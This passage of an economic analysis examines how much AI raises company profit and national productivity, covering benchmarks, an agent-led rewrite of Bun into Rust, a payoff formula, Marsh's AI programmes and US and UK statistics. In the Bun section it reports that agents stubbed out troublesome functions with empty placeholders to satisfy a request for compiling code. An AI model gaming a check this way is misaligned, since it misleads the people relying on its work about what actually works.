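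The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. When the index first appeared, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Fable 5 at 15.8%, a sixfold increase, though it still fell short of the professional on more than four-fifths of projects.

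AI has done much better on other benchmarks. OpenAI's GDPval also consists of realistic tasks from many occupations, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it while the economic effects of AI remained muted. An executive who bought AI because of such scores could easily have expected too much of it.

### Rewriting large programs in days

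In May 2026, Claude AI agents took 11 days to translate Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month, and the Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Bun's creator estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that a small team would have needed a full year to do the same work.

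Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, so the first copy's assumptions could not influence them.

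None of the translated code worked at first. The Rust compiler, which turns Rust code into a program a computer can run, listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them. Then they turned to Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks and worked on both the old and new versions because they are written in a third language. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the new version later passed on all six platforms tested.

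The agents needed supervision throughout. Early on, they undid each other's work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which technically satisfied the request. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems and changing the agents' instructions when he found them.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he had early access to Fable 5, so he has an interest in giving a favorable account. But some of his account can be checked. He says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence for this in his own copy of the program.

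Finishing the rewrite in 11 days also largely avoided a common cause of overruns in such projects. While engineers rewrite a program, their colleagues keep adding features to the old one, and the engineers then have to add those features to the new one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, describes how this can stretch a nine-month estimate to more than two years.

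In February 2026, one engineer also used AI to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular framework for websites, in about a week for roughly $1,100 in AI costs. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* reports that the result, vinext, covered 94% of the original's programming interface and had more than 1,700 tests of individual components. Its makers listed four conditions for their success, including a well-specified target, and thought the method would work far less well if any were missing.

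### Why a rewrite is easier than a chart

AI can translate half a million lines of code but can't reliably design a chart to Epoch's standard, mostly because the two tasks differ in how the worker finds out what is wanted and whether the result is right.

For Bun, the old program defined in every detail what the new one should do. An agent could use the compiler and the tests to check its work within minutes, so it could fail thousands of times and quickly try again. Nearly everything it needed to know was in the files. But Epoch's designer had to judge what a reader would understand at a glance and which details to leave out. No automatic test can check those judgments, and much of the relevant knowledge is in the heads of the staff.

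The two cases also differ in supervision. Epoch gave the models one attempt with no help, while Sumner corrected his agents for 11 days. If he had stopped after his first instruction, the Bun project might have counted as a failure too, and with similar guidance the models might have met more of Epoch's standards. But the type of task matters even when the supervision is the same. Within Epoch's test, where the same rules applied throughout, models did better on the well-defined tasks.

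### How large the gains are now

Workers report much bigger gains than the trials have measured. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated that the increase in value in March 2025 had been 1.3 times. METR was running its first trial then, and AI was slowing down the participants, a different group of people who also thought it was helping. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group surveyed, perhaps because they remembered that trial.

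AI can increase the speed of a person's work more than its value. Someone who can make charts three times as fast may make more of them, but the extra ones are usually less important. The Bun rewrite is an extreme case. AI gave Bun a more reliable program, but it did not save a year of wages, because Sumner would never have spent a year of his team's time on the rewrite.

Data on output also point to large gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The inference depends on the new code being as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues reject it. Anthropic is also a poor guide to other companies because its staff build the tools they use.

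The assumption about quality is a weak point. *Vibe Coding* reports on data that the software company Faros AI collects on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In these data, the developers' individual gains had lasted as of May 2026, but bugs per developer and failures per code change had grown several times faster than the gains. The data have no comparison group, so AI may not have caused all of the extra bugs. Still, a count of finished tasks will overstate the benefit if some of them have to be redone.

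The controlled studies support gains of zero to about 20% for people who use AI as an assistant, and larger gains for beginners. Those figures are probably too low for the tools of late 2026, though nobody has measured by how much. For software work with a precise target and good tests, an agent under skilled supervision can be more than ten times as fast as a team of people. On open-ended work, agents produce useful drafts that someone still has to check and fix.

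Most companies have all three kinds of work. Moving an insurer's old claims software to a new programming language is much like Sumner's task, if the software has good tests. Deciding whether a disputed claim is genuine is closer to the work at Epoch, because the decisive fact may be in an old email or an experienced claims handler's memory.

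## Where saved time is lost before it reaches profit

A company pays for an employee's whole week, but AI usually speeds up only some of the tasks in it. Staff then spend part of the saved time checking what the AI produced, and they may spend much of the rest on work that no customer pays for. The company also has to pay for the AI. A large gain on single tasks can therefore add very little to profit, even if nobody has made a mistake.

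This rough formula gives the effect on a year's profit:

Net gain = payroll × share of hours affected × time saved × share left after checking × share put to paying use − costs

The share of hours affected is the fraction of working time that staff spent, before AI, on tasks where they now use it. Time saved is the fraction by which AI shortens those tasks. Freed time has a paying use if the company sells more or spends less because of it. The table applies the formula to an imaginary company with a $100 million payroll. All figures are illustrative.

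| Step | Assumption | Value left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total payroll | | $100m |
| Work that AI touches | 40% of hours | $40m |
| Time saved on that work | 25% | $10m |
| Time left after checking and correction | 70% | $7m |
| Time put to paying use | 50% | $3.5m |
| Profit after paying for AI | Costs of $3m | $0.5m |

Staff at this company could truthfully say that AI saves them a tenth of their working time, worth $10 million, but the finance director could expect only $0.5 million of that to reach profit.

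If the company put 80% of the remaining time to paying use instead of 50%, its net gain would rise from $0.5 million to $2.6 million. A better AI system that saved 40% of the time instead of 25% would have the same effect if it cost the same, because the terms multiply and either change raises the gain before costs by 60%.

The whole gain would also disappear if staff spent slightly more time on corrections, leaving 60% of the saved time instead of 70%. One company could easily have a net gain while another with the same software and similar staff has a net loss, which may be one reason surveys find a few companies with large gains and many with none.

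The formula values a saved hour at what the company pays for it. This value is about right when the company uses the freed time to cut its wage bill. The value is too low for a law firm that can sell an extra hour at three times the lawyer's pay, and too high for a company that can sell its extra output only at a discount.

### The part of the work that AI touches

Forty percent is a generous assumption for most companies today, since US employees in the survey for *Firm Data on AI* used AI for less than 5% of a 40-hour week. If employees at the imaginary company used AI for 5% of their hours, the saved time would be worth $1.25 million, and the part put to profitable use about $440,000.

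The company would also spend much less than $3 million on such light use. If it had 1,000 employees and paid $30 a month for each licence, it would pay $360,000 a year and keep about $80,000, less than the average cost of one employee. Many of the executives who see no effect on productivity may be in this position.

AI agents could raise this share quickly because they can take over whole projects, as they did when they rewrote Bun. But a company has a limited amount of work with a precise target and good tests. Once agents have done that work, the rest is harder to hand over, and staff have to check more of it.

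### Checking and correction

Checking AI work can cost a company more than the AI saves, because the person who checks often earns more than the person who used the AI. Suppose an analyst who costs $40 an hour uses AI to save an hour on a report, and a manager who costs $120 an hour spends an extra 20 minutes looking for mistakes in it. The hour saved and the extra checking are each worth $40, so the company saves 40 minutes of work but no money.

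How much checking makes sense depends on what a mistake costs. If one letter in 50 contains an error that costs $1,000 to fix, the average cost is $20 a letter, and a $10 check that catches most of the errors is worthwhile. If the same error costs $100, the average is only $2, and the company should send the letters unchecked. So companies whose mistakes are cheap can keep more of the time that AI saves. Insurance businesses can keep less, because a badly worded policy may cause no trouble until a client makes a large claim years later.

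Better models should make fewer errors, but they may not reduce checking by as much. In Epoch AI's tests of whole tasks, even the best model missed about a fifth of the requirements, and a reviewer does not know in advance which ones it missed.

### The slowest step

Speeding up one step helps less than it seems to if the rest of the process stays the same. If AI halves a two-day step in a ten-day process, the process still takes nine days, and it would take eight even if AI did the step instantly. An insurance broker might draft a proposal in half the time but still wait as long as before for the client's documents and the insurer's answer. Few clients would pay extra to get the result a day earlier.

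The same problem can limit how much work a department finishes. In a hypothetical claims department, staff draft 25 decisions a day and senior colleagues can approve up to 30. If AI doubles the number of drafts to 50, the department completes 30 decisions a day, a gain of only a fifth, and the other 20 drafts join the queue every day. The drafting staff are twice as productive at their own task and would say so in a survey. In the formula, this loss appears as a low share of time put to paying use.

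To get the rest of the gain, the department has to change the approval step. If it let 20 routine decisions a day go out without a senior colleague's approval, it would complete all 50. That change would add 20 decisions a day without any improvement in the AI, compared with the five added by bringing in the AI.

The chief technology officer of the broker McGill said that the company gained more efficiency from revisiting processes that already used AI than from introducing AI in the first place (O'Hanlon, 2026, *McGill says AI's 'best' productivity gains come second time around*). A plausible explanation is that a company may only see the slowest step in a process after it has sped up the steps around it.

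However, AI also improved a great deal between most companies' first and second attempts, and staff had time to learn how to use it. If McGill gained from changing its process, other companies should redesign their work now, but if it gained mainly from better models, they could wait and get much of the benefit by upgrading their software. McGill could separate the two effects by running the newer model in the old process and comparing the results. Its report also comes from only one company, and it concerns efficiency, so the later losses on the way to profit still apply.

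### Freed time that nobody pays for

AI usually frees small amounts of time in many jobs. If ten people each save four hours a week, the company gains 40 hours, the equivalent of one full-time job. But it still needs all ten people, so the wage bill stays the same.

The company can turn those hours into money by selling more, if it has customers waiting. It can also reduce overtime, take back work from contractors, or combine the remaining tasks into nine jobs. Dismissing the tenth person is expensive and unpopular, so many companies will prefer to wait until someone leaves. A company of 1,000 people with annual staff turnover of 10% loses about 100 people a year. If AI freed the equivalent of 50 jobs, the company could cut all 50 in six months without dismissing anyone, provided people left the right teams or colleagues could move to fill the gaps.

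The best evidence on this step comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The surveys, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, covered 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accounting, software development, customer support and teaching.

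They then compared changes in pay and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who did not. Since adopters may differ from other workers, they also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that didn't. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%.

Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time on average. That would be worth $3 million at the imaginary company before the later losses, compared with $10 million in the table. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers' pay. A 3% gain would raise pay by about 0.1% to 0.2%, which is far too little to detect.

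The result for hours is more informative about the payoff. If employers had used the saved time to cut paid hours, those hours should have fallen by up to 3%, which the study would have detected. So employers in these occupations mostly did not save money that way. They may still have gained from more or better work in the same hours, which records of pay and hours do not measure.

About 8% of the workers also reported that chatbots had created new tasks for them, including some who did not use chatbots themselves. Teachers, for example, had to work out whether pupils had written their own homework. A company that measures only the time its AI users save will miss this extra work, which may be done by people in other departments.

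The study is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it predates the wide use of agents. An agent that finishes a day's work alone would be much more likely to affect paid hours than a chatbot that saves a few minutes. The results may also differ outside Denmark, in countries where unions have less influence on pay.

In a related warning about cognitive load, which Lisay reported in September, Marsh argued that AI makes employees busier. Employers' mistaken assumption is presumably that AI lightens the load. AI could add to it by taking over the routine tasks that gave people some rest, leaving them with difficult decisions and a stream of AI output to check. Employers may also expect more from people who have AI.

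A company earns more if its busier employees are serving more customers, but not if they are checking drafts that nobody needed. Marsh concluded instead that employers need to reconsider their staff benefits, and described the consequences for benefits as immediate and largely unaddressed. Marsh advises employers on benefits, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But exhaustion could reduce the payoff if it led to more sick leave or resignations, and those costs would not appear in the budget for AI.

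### Paying for AI and sharing the gain

Licences are the easiest cost to see. Companies may also pay for the amount of text or computation their staff's requests involve, and this cost can grow quickly when agents work for hours on one task. Even if a training course is free, the company pays for the time employees spend on it. An eight-hour day of training for 1,000 employees who cost $50 an hour each comes to $400,000, which is most of the annual profit in the table.

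Redesigning work takes managers' time and often requires consultants. A company that cuts staff to turn saved time into lower wage costs may also have to pay severance. Many of these costs come once, at the start, while the savings recur every year. A company that judges its AI programme after twelve months will therefore be comparing those one-time costs with no more than a year of savings.

Competition can then take away part of what remains. *Inside Marsh's AI build* (Green, 2026) cites Accenture research in which 86% of insurance organisations planned to increase AI spending this year. When most companies in an industry buy similar tools, they can all cut their prices, and customers get much of the benefit.

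This can make useful AI look like a mistake. If falling prices cost the company in the table $0.7 million a year, its profit falls by $0.2 million despite its $0.5 million gain from AI. A manager who compares profit before and after AI would conclude that the project had failed. But prices would have fallen even if this one company had not adopted AI, and it would then have lost the full $0.7 million, so AI still leaves it $0.5 million better off. The AI productivity gap that companies measure can therefore include gains from AI that went to customers as lower prices.

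Insurance brokers could also lose revenue because of insurers' productivity gains. According to the company's *Annual Report 2025*, commissions often depend on the premiums that clients pay, and falling premium rates held back Marsh's growth that year. If a client's premium falls by 10%, a broker on a fixed percentage earns 10% less for the same work. Marsh does not blame AI for the fall in premiums, but if insurers use AI to cut costs and compete on price, premiums could fall and reduce brokers' commissions.

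### Gains that the accounts miss

Some benefits never appear in the accounts as a return on AI. If an AI tool finds a gap in a client's insurance and the broker closes it, the client avoids a loss and the broker may avoid a lawsuit, but nobody records the avoided loss or lawsuit.

The gain from better service can be just as hard to see. A broker with 1,000 clients who each pay $50,000 a year might keep 91% of them instead of 90% because AI helps its staff answer faster. The ten additional clients bring in $500,000, as much as the whole net gain in the table. But the number of clients who leave could easily vary by ten from year to year by chance, so the broker could not tell from one year's figures whether AI had made a difference.

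Accounts can miss harm in the same way. A faulty policy or weak code may cost nothing until long after the company has counted the time it saved. The unmeasured effects may not be positive on balance, although companies that use AI mainly to improve their work probably have more hidden gains than those that use it mainly to work faster.

### A million prompts a week at Marsh

Marsh is a useful test of this reasoning because it uses AI heavily and publishes detailed accounts. Its staff use LenAI, an assistant that its Dublin innovation centre built with Oliver Wyman. It runs on a private version of OpenAI's models. Puneet Satyawadi, the chief operating officer of Marsh International, told Green in August 2026 that he used to be pleased with 3,000 to 5,000 prompts a month, but that staff had entered a million in the previous week.

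If that figure covers the whole group, it comes to about ten prompts a week for each of more than 95,000 employees, or two every working day. Use is widespread but not especially heavy. An employee might use a prompt to get a full analysis of a client's coverage or to make an email more polite, so the count alone gives little idea of the payoff.

The formula can give a rough range. If each prompt saved five minutes, a million prompts a week would save about 83,000 hours, or around 2% of the group's working time. Marsh spent $15.6 billion on pay and benefits in 2025, so that time would be worth about $340 million a year. After the same losses to checking and unused time as in the table, about $120 million would remain before costs. If each prompt saved only one minute, about $24 million would remain. The minutes saved per prompt are guesses, and the wide range shows that a company can learn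 little from counting prompts.

Marsh uses its AI usage data for planning. Staff had built roughly 2,000 reusable AI tools for particular types of job, up from about 1,800 a month earlier, and an internal group turns such ideas into funded investments. This should help Marsh avoid building things nobody wants. But staff may use AI most for tasks they find tedious, which may not be the tasks where it earns the most money. A tool that a few specialists use twice a month to negotiate very large contracts could be worth more than a popular tool for summarising meetings.

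Satyawadi told Green that Marsh has more data than any other broker and that client-facing staff can use AI to analyse it, which he called a "massive differentiator". If rivals can buy the same models but not the same data, Marsh may be able to keep more of its gain despite competition. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on clients noticing that the advice is better and being willing to pay for it.

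Marsh is in a good position to measure the effect. It gave a newer platform, LenWork, to 27,000 people within weeks, which would have left most of the group without it at that point. Until everyone has it, Marsh could compare similar teams with and without it, as economists did with the customer support assistant.

### Thrive and the savings target

In the third quarter of 2025, Marsh launched Thrive, a three-year programme to increase growth and efficiency. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Thrive would include "automation efforts and workforce actions" and that Marsh would reinvest part of the savings in growth. It put the expected savings at about $400 million and the charges at about $500 million.

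In its annual report, Marsh describes the $400 million from Thrive as annualised savings, the amount it expects to save each year once the programme is complete. The $500 million is the programme's cost over the whole three years. The press account could give the impression that $400 million is the total saving over those three years, which would mean Thrive loses money during that time.

Marsh expects the costs and savings of its efficiency programme to build up evenly. On that schedule, it would spend about $167 million a year, while its annual rate of saving would rise steadily from zero to $400 million. Total savings would not catch up with total costs until early 2028, after about two and a half years. Gallagher's respondents expected to wait a similar time, 28 months, for a return on AI.

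Marsh reportedly raised the savings target to $600 million in October 2026, the same month Sellers described the company as looking to cut even more costs. The original target equals just 2.6% of what Marsh spent on pay and benefits in 2025, and the higher one equals 3.9%. Only some of these savings will come from AI.

### How much of the saving comes from AI

Marsh expects Thrive's savings to come from better processes, automation and changes to how it organises its global operations, but it gives one total for all three. Automation can mean AI or ordinary software that fills in forms. Thrive also combines Marsh's operations and technology teams in a new unit, Business and Client Services. A company that merges several technology teams can usually do without some managers and duplicate systems, whether or not it uses AI.

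The costs so far look much like those of an ordinary restructuring. Marsh spent $150 million on Thrive in 2025, mainly on severance. In 2024 it spent $221 million on an earlier restructuring, mostly on severance and leaving offices. So Marsh was already cutting costs before Thrive, and would probably have continued without generative AI.

Marsh's profit margins also make it hard to credit AI. Its adjusted operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating profit excluding certain unusual items, rose by 0.3 percentage points in 2025 to 27.1%. That was the 18th annual increase in a row. Since 2008 the margin has risen by more than 18 points, or about one point a year, so the rise in 2025 was smaller than average. The trend began long before the company had any generative AI to use, so the increases of the last three years alone don't show that AI is making Marsh more profitable.

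AI had not visibly reduced Marsh's payroll as a share of revenue by the end of 2025. Pay and benefits took 57.6% of revenue in 2023, 57.2% in 2024 and 57.7% in 2025. The purchase of McGriff, another broker, complicates the comparison because it brought in new staff and retention payments as well as revenue. Thrive had also only just begun. These figures don't rule out a gain from AI, but any gain was small enough that the acquisition could have hidden it.

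There is more evidence of a link with AI in 2026. Sellers reported in October that mid- and back-office roles at Marsh were shrinking as AI changed the work, and that the company had begun to "harvest some attrition". This presumably means that Marsh is not replacing some of the people who leave, which is the cheapest way to turn freed time into money. It suggests that Marsh is getting past a step where many companies lose most of their gain. But the merger of its operations teams would also shrink these roles, so it is unclear how much of the fall in headcount is due to AI.

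According to Sellers, executives intend to spend the savings on new producers, the insurance industry's term for people who bring in clients. If Marsh saves $10 million in the back office and spends $10 million on producers, its profit does not change that year. The payoff comes later, if the producers win enough business, and it will then look like a return on hiring because the accounts would not show that savings from AI paid for the new producers.

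In McKinsey's leading group, AI accounts for at least 5% of operating profit. For Marsh, which earned $6.2 billion in 2025, that would be about $311 million. To reach that level through internal savings alone, Marsh would need AI to produce almost four-fifths of Thrive's original savings target, or just over half of the higher target, and would have to keep the money instead of reinvesting it. That seems unlikely. A company can use AI widely and cut costs, yet still fall short of McKinsey's leading group.

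Other events are also large enough to obscure the savings. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marsh Q3 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter adjusted operating income of $1.5 billion, up 6% from a year earlier. In the same quarter, Marsh took $144 million of charges for litigation connected with the failed finance company Greensill. Those charges were larger than Thrive's original savings target, which works out at $100 million a quarter.

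### Buying Synpulse

Oliver Wyman's planned purchase of Synpulse, also part of Marsh's AI strategy, would give Marsh more people who can sell technology advice. LenAI and Thrive may instead help Marsh do its existing work at lower cost.

If the deal closes on the schedule Cueto reported, it will add revenue to Marsh's accounts in 2027, while Thrive's savings are growing. The extra revenue will not be evidence that Marsh's existing staff have become more productive, because it will be earned by staff who joined through the acquisition. Marsh usually separates acquired growth from underlying growth. Its revenue grew 10% in 2025, with 6 points from acquisitions and 4 from underlying growth.

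The costs are harder to separate. Marsh spent about $211 million in 2025 on integrating McGriff and retaining its staff, after $60 million the year before, and expected to spend about $250 million more over the following two years. Synpulse may cost far less to integrate, but the work will occupy some of the same technology teams that are supposed to deliver Thrive.

Marsh may well earn more from selling advice about AI than from using it. Revenue in its management consulting business rose 14% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., before any contribution from Synpulse. Some of that growth probably came from clients who wanted help with AI, though the figure covers every kind of consulting. When a client pays Oliver Wyman to redesign its work around AI, Marsh gets the revenue immediately, but the client has to wait for a return on what it spent.

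## Whether national productivity figures show a gain from AI

US productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, and AI may account for a small part of the improvement, most of which came before companies made much use of generative AI. No effect is visible yet in Britain. National figures don't show whether AI is profitable for the companies that buy it, because a company's profit and a country's productivity can move in different directions.

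### When profit and national output part ways

The imaginary company with a $100 million payroll gained $3.5 million from AI before costs and kept only $0.5 million. If the other $3 million went to AI suppliers who spent $1 million on electricity, equipment and staff to serve it, the economy is $2.5 million better off, five times what the company keeps. Rivals may force the company to cut its prices until it keeps none of its $0.5 million. Statisticians adjust output for price changes, so they still record the gain if they measure prices correctly.

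AI can also raise a company's profit with little or no gain in national productivity. A broker that writes better proposals with AI may win $1 million of business from a competitor. Its profit rises and the competitor's falls, but the country produces no more insurance advice than before. And if a company replaces staff with AI and those workers move to less productive jobs, the company's profit may rise while national productivity hardly changes.

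### The precedent of the computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US companies had by then been buying computers for decades, yet productivity growth had been slow since the early 1970s, at roughly 1.5% a year. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* applies Solow's remark to AI in Britain.

From the mid-1990s, productivity growth rose to nearly 3% a year for about a decade. Economists credited much of this to information technology, including both the companies that made computers faster and cheaper and the retailers and other businesses that had reorganised around them. Between 2007 and 2019, growth was back to 1.5% a year.

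The episode is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because its effects are hard to find after four years. But it offers little reassurance to a company that needs to recover its spending quickly, since the boom in 1998 came too late for one that bought computers in 1987 and needed its money back by 1990.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation for such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new technology requires companies to train staff, reorganise work and build new processes. The trained staff and new processes are an asset, much like a machine, but national accounts mostly leave it out. Measured productivity therefore understates actual productivity while companies build the asset and overstates it once they use it.

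Suppose 100 people produce $10 million of goods a year. In the first year of an AI project, ten of them redesign the work instead of producing goods. Measured output falls to $9 million, although the ten have built new processes worth $1 million. In the second year, the ten return to production, and the new processes raise output to $10.5 million.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $9m | $10.5m |
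| Processes built, which statistics omit | $1m | 0 |
| Yearly cost of using the processes | 0 | $0.3m |
| Measured productivity, compared with before | 10% lower | 5% higher |
| True productivity, compared with before | Unchanged | About 2% higher |

The $0.3 million covers the value the processes lose as they go out of date and a normal return on the money invested in them. A full account would treat it as a cost of capital, as it does for a machine. Because the statistics omit this cost, they attribute the whole $0.5 million increase to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

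People can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing figure, so it matters how many companies it describes. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, divides companies into three groups in an interview reported by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Some have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have not yet gained from it, which lowers their productivity. Perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. Most barely use AI. If Furman is right, the J-curve explains the results of a minority of companies, and the national effect is small mainly because most companies use AI so little.

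### What the US figures show

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% from the previous quarter, the fastest quarterly growth since 2020.

The quarterly figure is a poor guide to AI's effect on productivity. The first estimate was 3.6%, and the revision of 1.3 percentage points is larger than most economists' estimates of what AI might add in a whole year. The longer comparison is more useful. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Over nearly seven years, the extra 0.8 percentage points a year have raised output per hour by about 5.5%.

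Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or roughly a tenth of that. The timing supports a low estimate. Growth over the latest year was almost the same as the average since 2019, even though the share of businesses using AI rose by about two-fifths. If AI were the main cause of the faster growth, growth should have sped up as AI spread, unless something else was slowing it down.

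Labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same interviewer that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP had fallen in 2026. He said this in July, before the strong third quarter, so his conclusion about 2026 may be out of date.

One set of figures in the release fits a more optimistic view. At corporations outside finance, productivity rose by 5.0% over the year and profit per unit of output by 18.7%. Some companies are clearly doing very well, but the figures combine those that sell AI with those that buy it. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly.

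### Attempts to isolate AI's part

The US national accounts don't list AI separately, so researchers have to infer its effect. One way is to compare industries. If AI raises productivity, productivity should grow faster in the industries whose work AI can do than in the rest.

In a Federal Reserve research note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Information, finance, and professional and business services were the most exposed, while construction, hospitality, transport and utilities were among the least. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, but it had also done so before generative AI, and the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady. A widening gap between the groups would have been better evidence that AI affected productivity.

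In a later Federal Reserve paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view by looking at the timing. They judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They completed most of the analysis in June. In March, Goldman Sachs had also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, although it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*.

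Highfill and Samuels (2026) got a more positive result in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. They work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The result was less robust when they assumed a different date for when AI became widespread. This is a serious weakness because nobody knows the right date, and surveys of AI use differ too much to establish it.

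The strongest case that the gains are already visible comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% across the whole economy. The sector has long grown faster than the rest of the economy on this measure, but its average since 2010 was only 7.7%.

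The sector employs only 1.8% of US workers, but each produced about four times the national average in early 2024, so the sector accounts for roughly 7% of output. Growth six percentage points above its own average would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth, close to half the amount by which national growth exceeded its average.

A large effect in one small sector could explain a good part of a strong year for productivity growth, but that effect may come from selling AI rather than using it. The information sector includes data centres, which produce a great deal with few staff. If a cloud company fills a new building with chips and rents them out, its output per worker jumps even if no employee works any faster. The St. Louis Fed considers an AI effect possible, and the data do not support a much stronger claim.

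Deutsche Bank's outlook for 2027 is similarly optimistic. According to 金融界's *AI撑增长、风险暗中发酵* (2026), it describes productivity as rising faster in AI-intensive industries. Innes (2026), in *Deutsche Bank's 2027 Outlook*, writes that the bank expects AI investment to begin delivering a "more visible productivity dividend". Soto and colleagues also found faster growth in exposed industries, so the disagreement is mostly about whether AI caused it.

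### Britain

McKinsey ran a similar comparison on British industries. It took each sector's productivity growth over the past year, subtracted the sector's average for 2014 to 2019, and checked whether the sectors most exposed to AI had improved the most. It found no meaningful correlation. Productivity growth had sped up in professional services, but also in water and waste, retail and wholesale, and business support services such as cleaning.

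Productivity in Britain's information and communication sector grew by 4.6%, which doesn't suggest an AI effect because the sector's earlier average was 6.5%. A similar comparison for the United States shows the opposite. British companies may be slower to use AI, but the United States also has far more of the data centres and cloud companies that raise the sector's output.

McKinsey gives low adoption as one reason for the missing gain. About a quarter of British businesses had adopted AI by December 2025, and in a government survey 60% of employers had no plans to use it. The other main reason it gives is what it calls leakage, the loss of gains on the way from tasks to companies to the economy. Much of this happens inside the firm, but some happens in the market. A company that becomes better or cheaper may win customers slowly because customers are loyal to their current supplier or find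 switching a nuisance.

Even a fair-sized gain from AI might not be visible in the UK data. McKinsey cites research that found a productivity gain of around 4% at firms that adopt AI. If a quarter of the economy gained 4%, national productivity would rise by 1% in total, or about 0.3% a year over three years. Yet for the year to the end of 2025, one official measure of British productivity showed a fall of 0.5% and the other, based on payroll records, showed a rise of 1.6%, a difference of 2.1 percentage points.

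In McKinsey's US sample, shifts of business between companies provided 0.9 of the 2.1 points of yearly productivity growth between 2011 and 2019, as productive companies expanded and unproductive ones shrank or closed. If AI's gains spread in the same way, the national figures could look excellent while companies that were slow to benefit lost customers.

### What data-centre investment does to the figures

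AI has had a much clearer effect on spending than on productivity. Innes reports Deutsche Bank's estimate that AI-related investment has recently added about 0.9 percentage points to annualised US growth, before subtracting imported equipment. This figure measures spending on AI, so it would be just as large if the data centres proved useless.

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million, spending $70 million on imported servers and $30 million on local construction. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by $30 million because it counts only what the country produces. Soto and colleagues found that in quarters when imports surged, they offset much of the investment. Productivity is output per hour, and the builders' hours are included, so it barely changes if they produce about as much per hour as other workers.

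Once the data centre opens, it might produce $40 million of computing a year with 50 staff, which would raise national output per hour. Most of the increase would come from having more equipment per worker, which economists call capital deepening, and total factor productivity (TFP) may not rise at all.

Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, also distinguishes between spending now and gains later. He said the buildout was raising demand and prices, and he gave no date for the productivity gains (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Deutsche Bank expects growth in equipment spending to slow from about 16% in late 2026 to 10% in 2027. The boost to GDP from investment could therefore shrink in the same year that companies start to benefit more from AI, and the improvement would not be visible from GDP growth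 alone.

### Employment

AI could also raise productivity by reducing the hours companies need. US output rose by 2.6% in the year to the third quarter while hours worked rose by only 0.2%, which might reflect AI replacing workers. But Deutsche Bank points out that an ageing population and limits on immigration have slowed workforce growth. It estimates that the economy needs only 25,000 to 50,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, and expects unemployment to stay just above 4%. If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, unemployment should be rising.

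Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on employment as small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and to people in a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers are hiring fewer young people but not laying off more of them. But Highfill and Samuels associate AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. These conflicting results support the view in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

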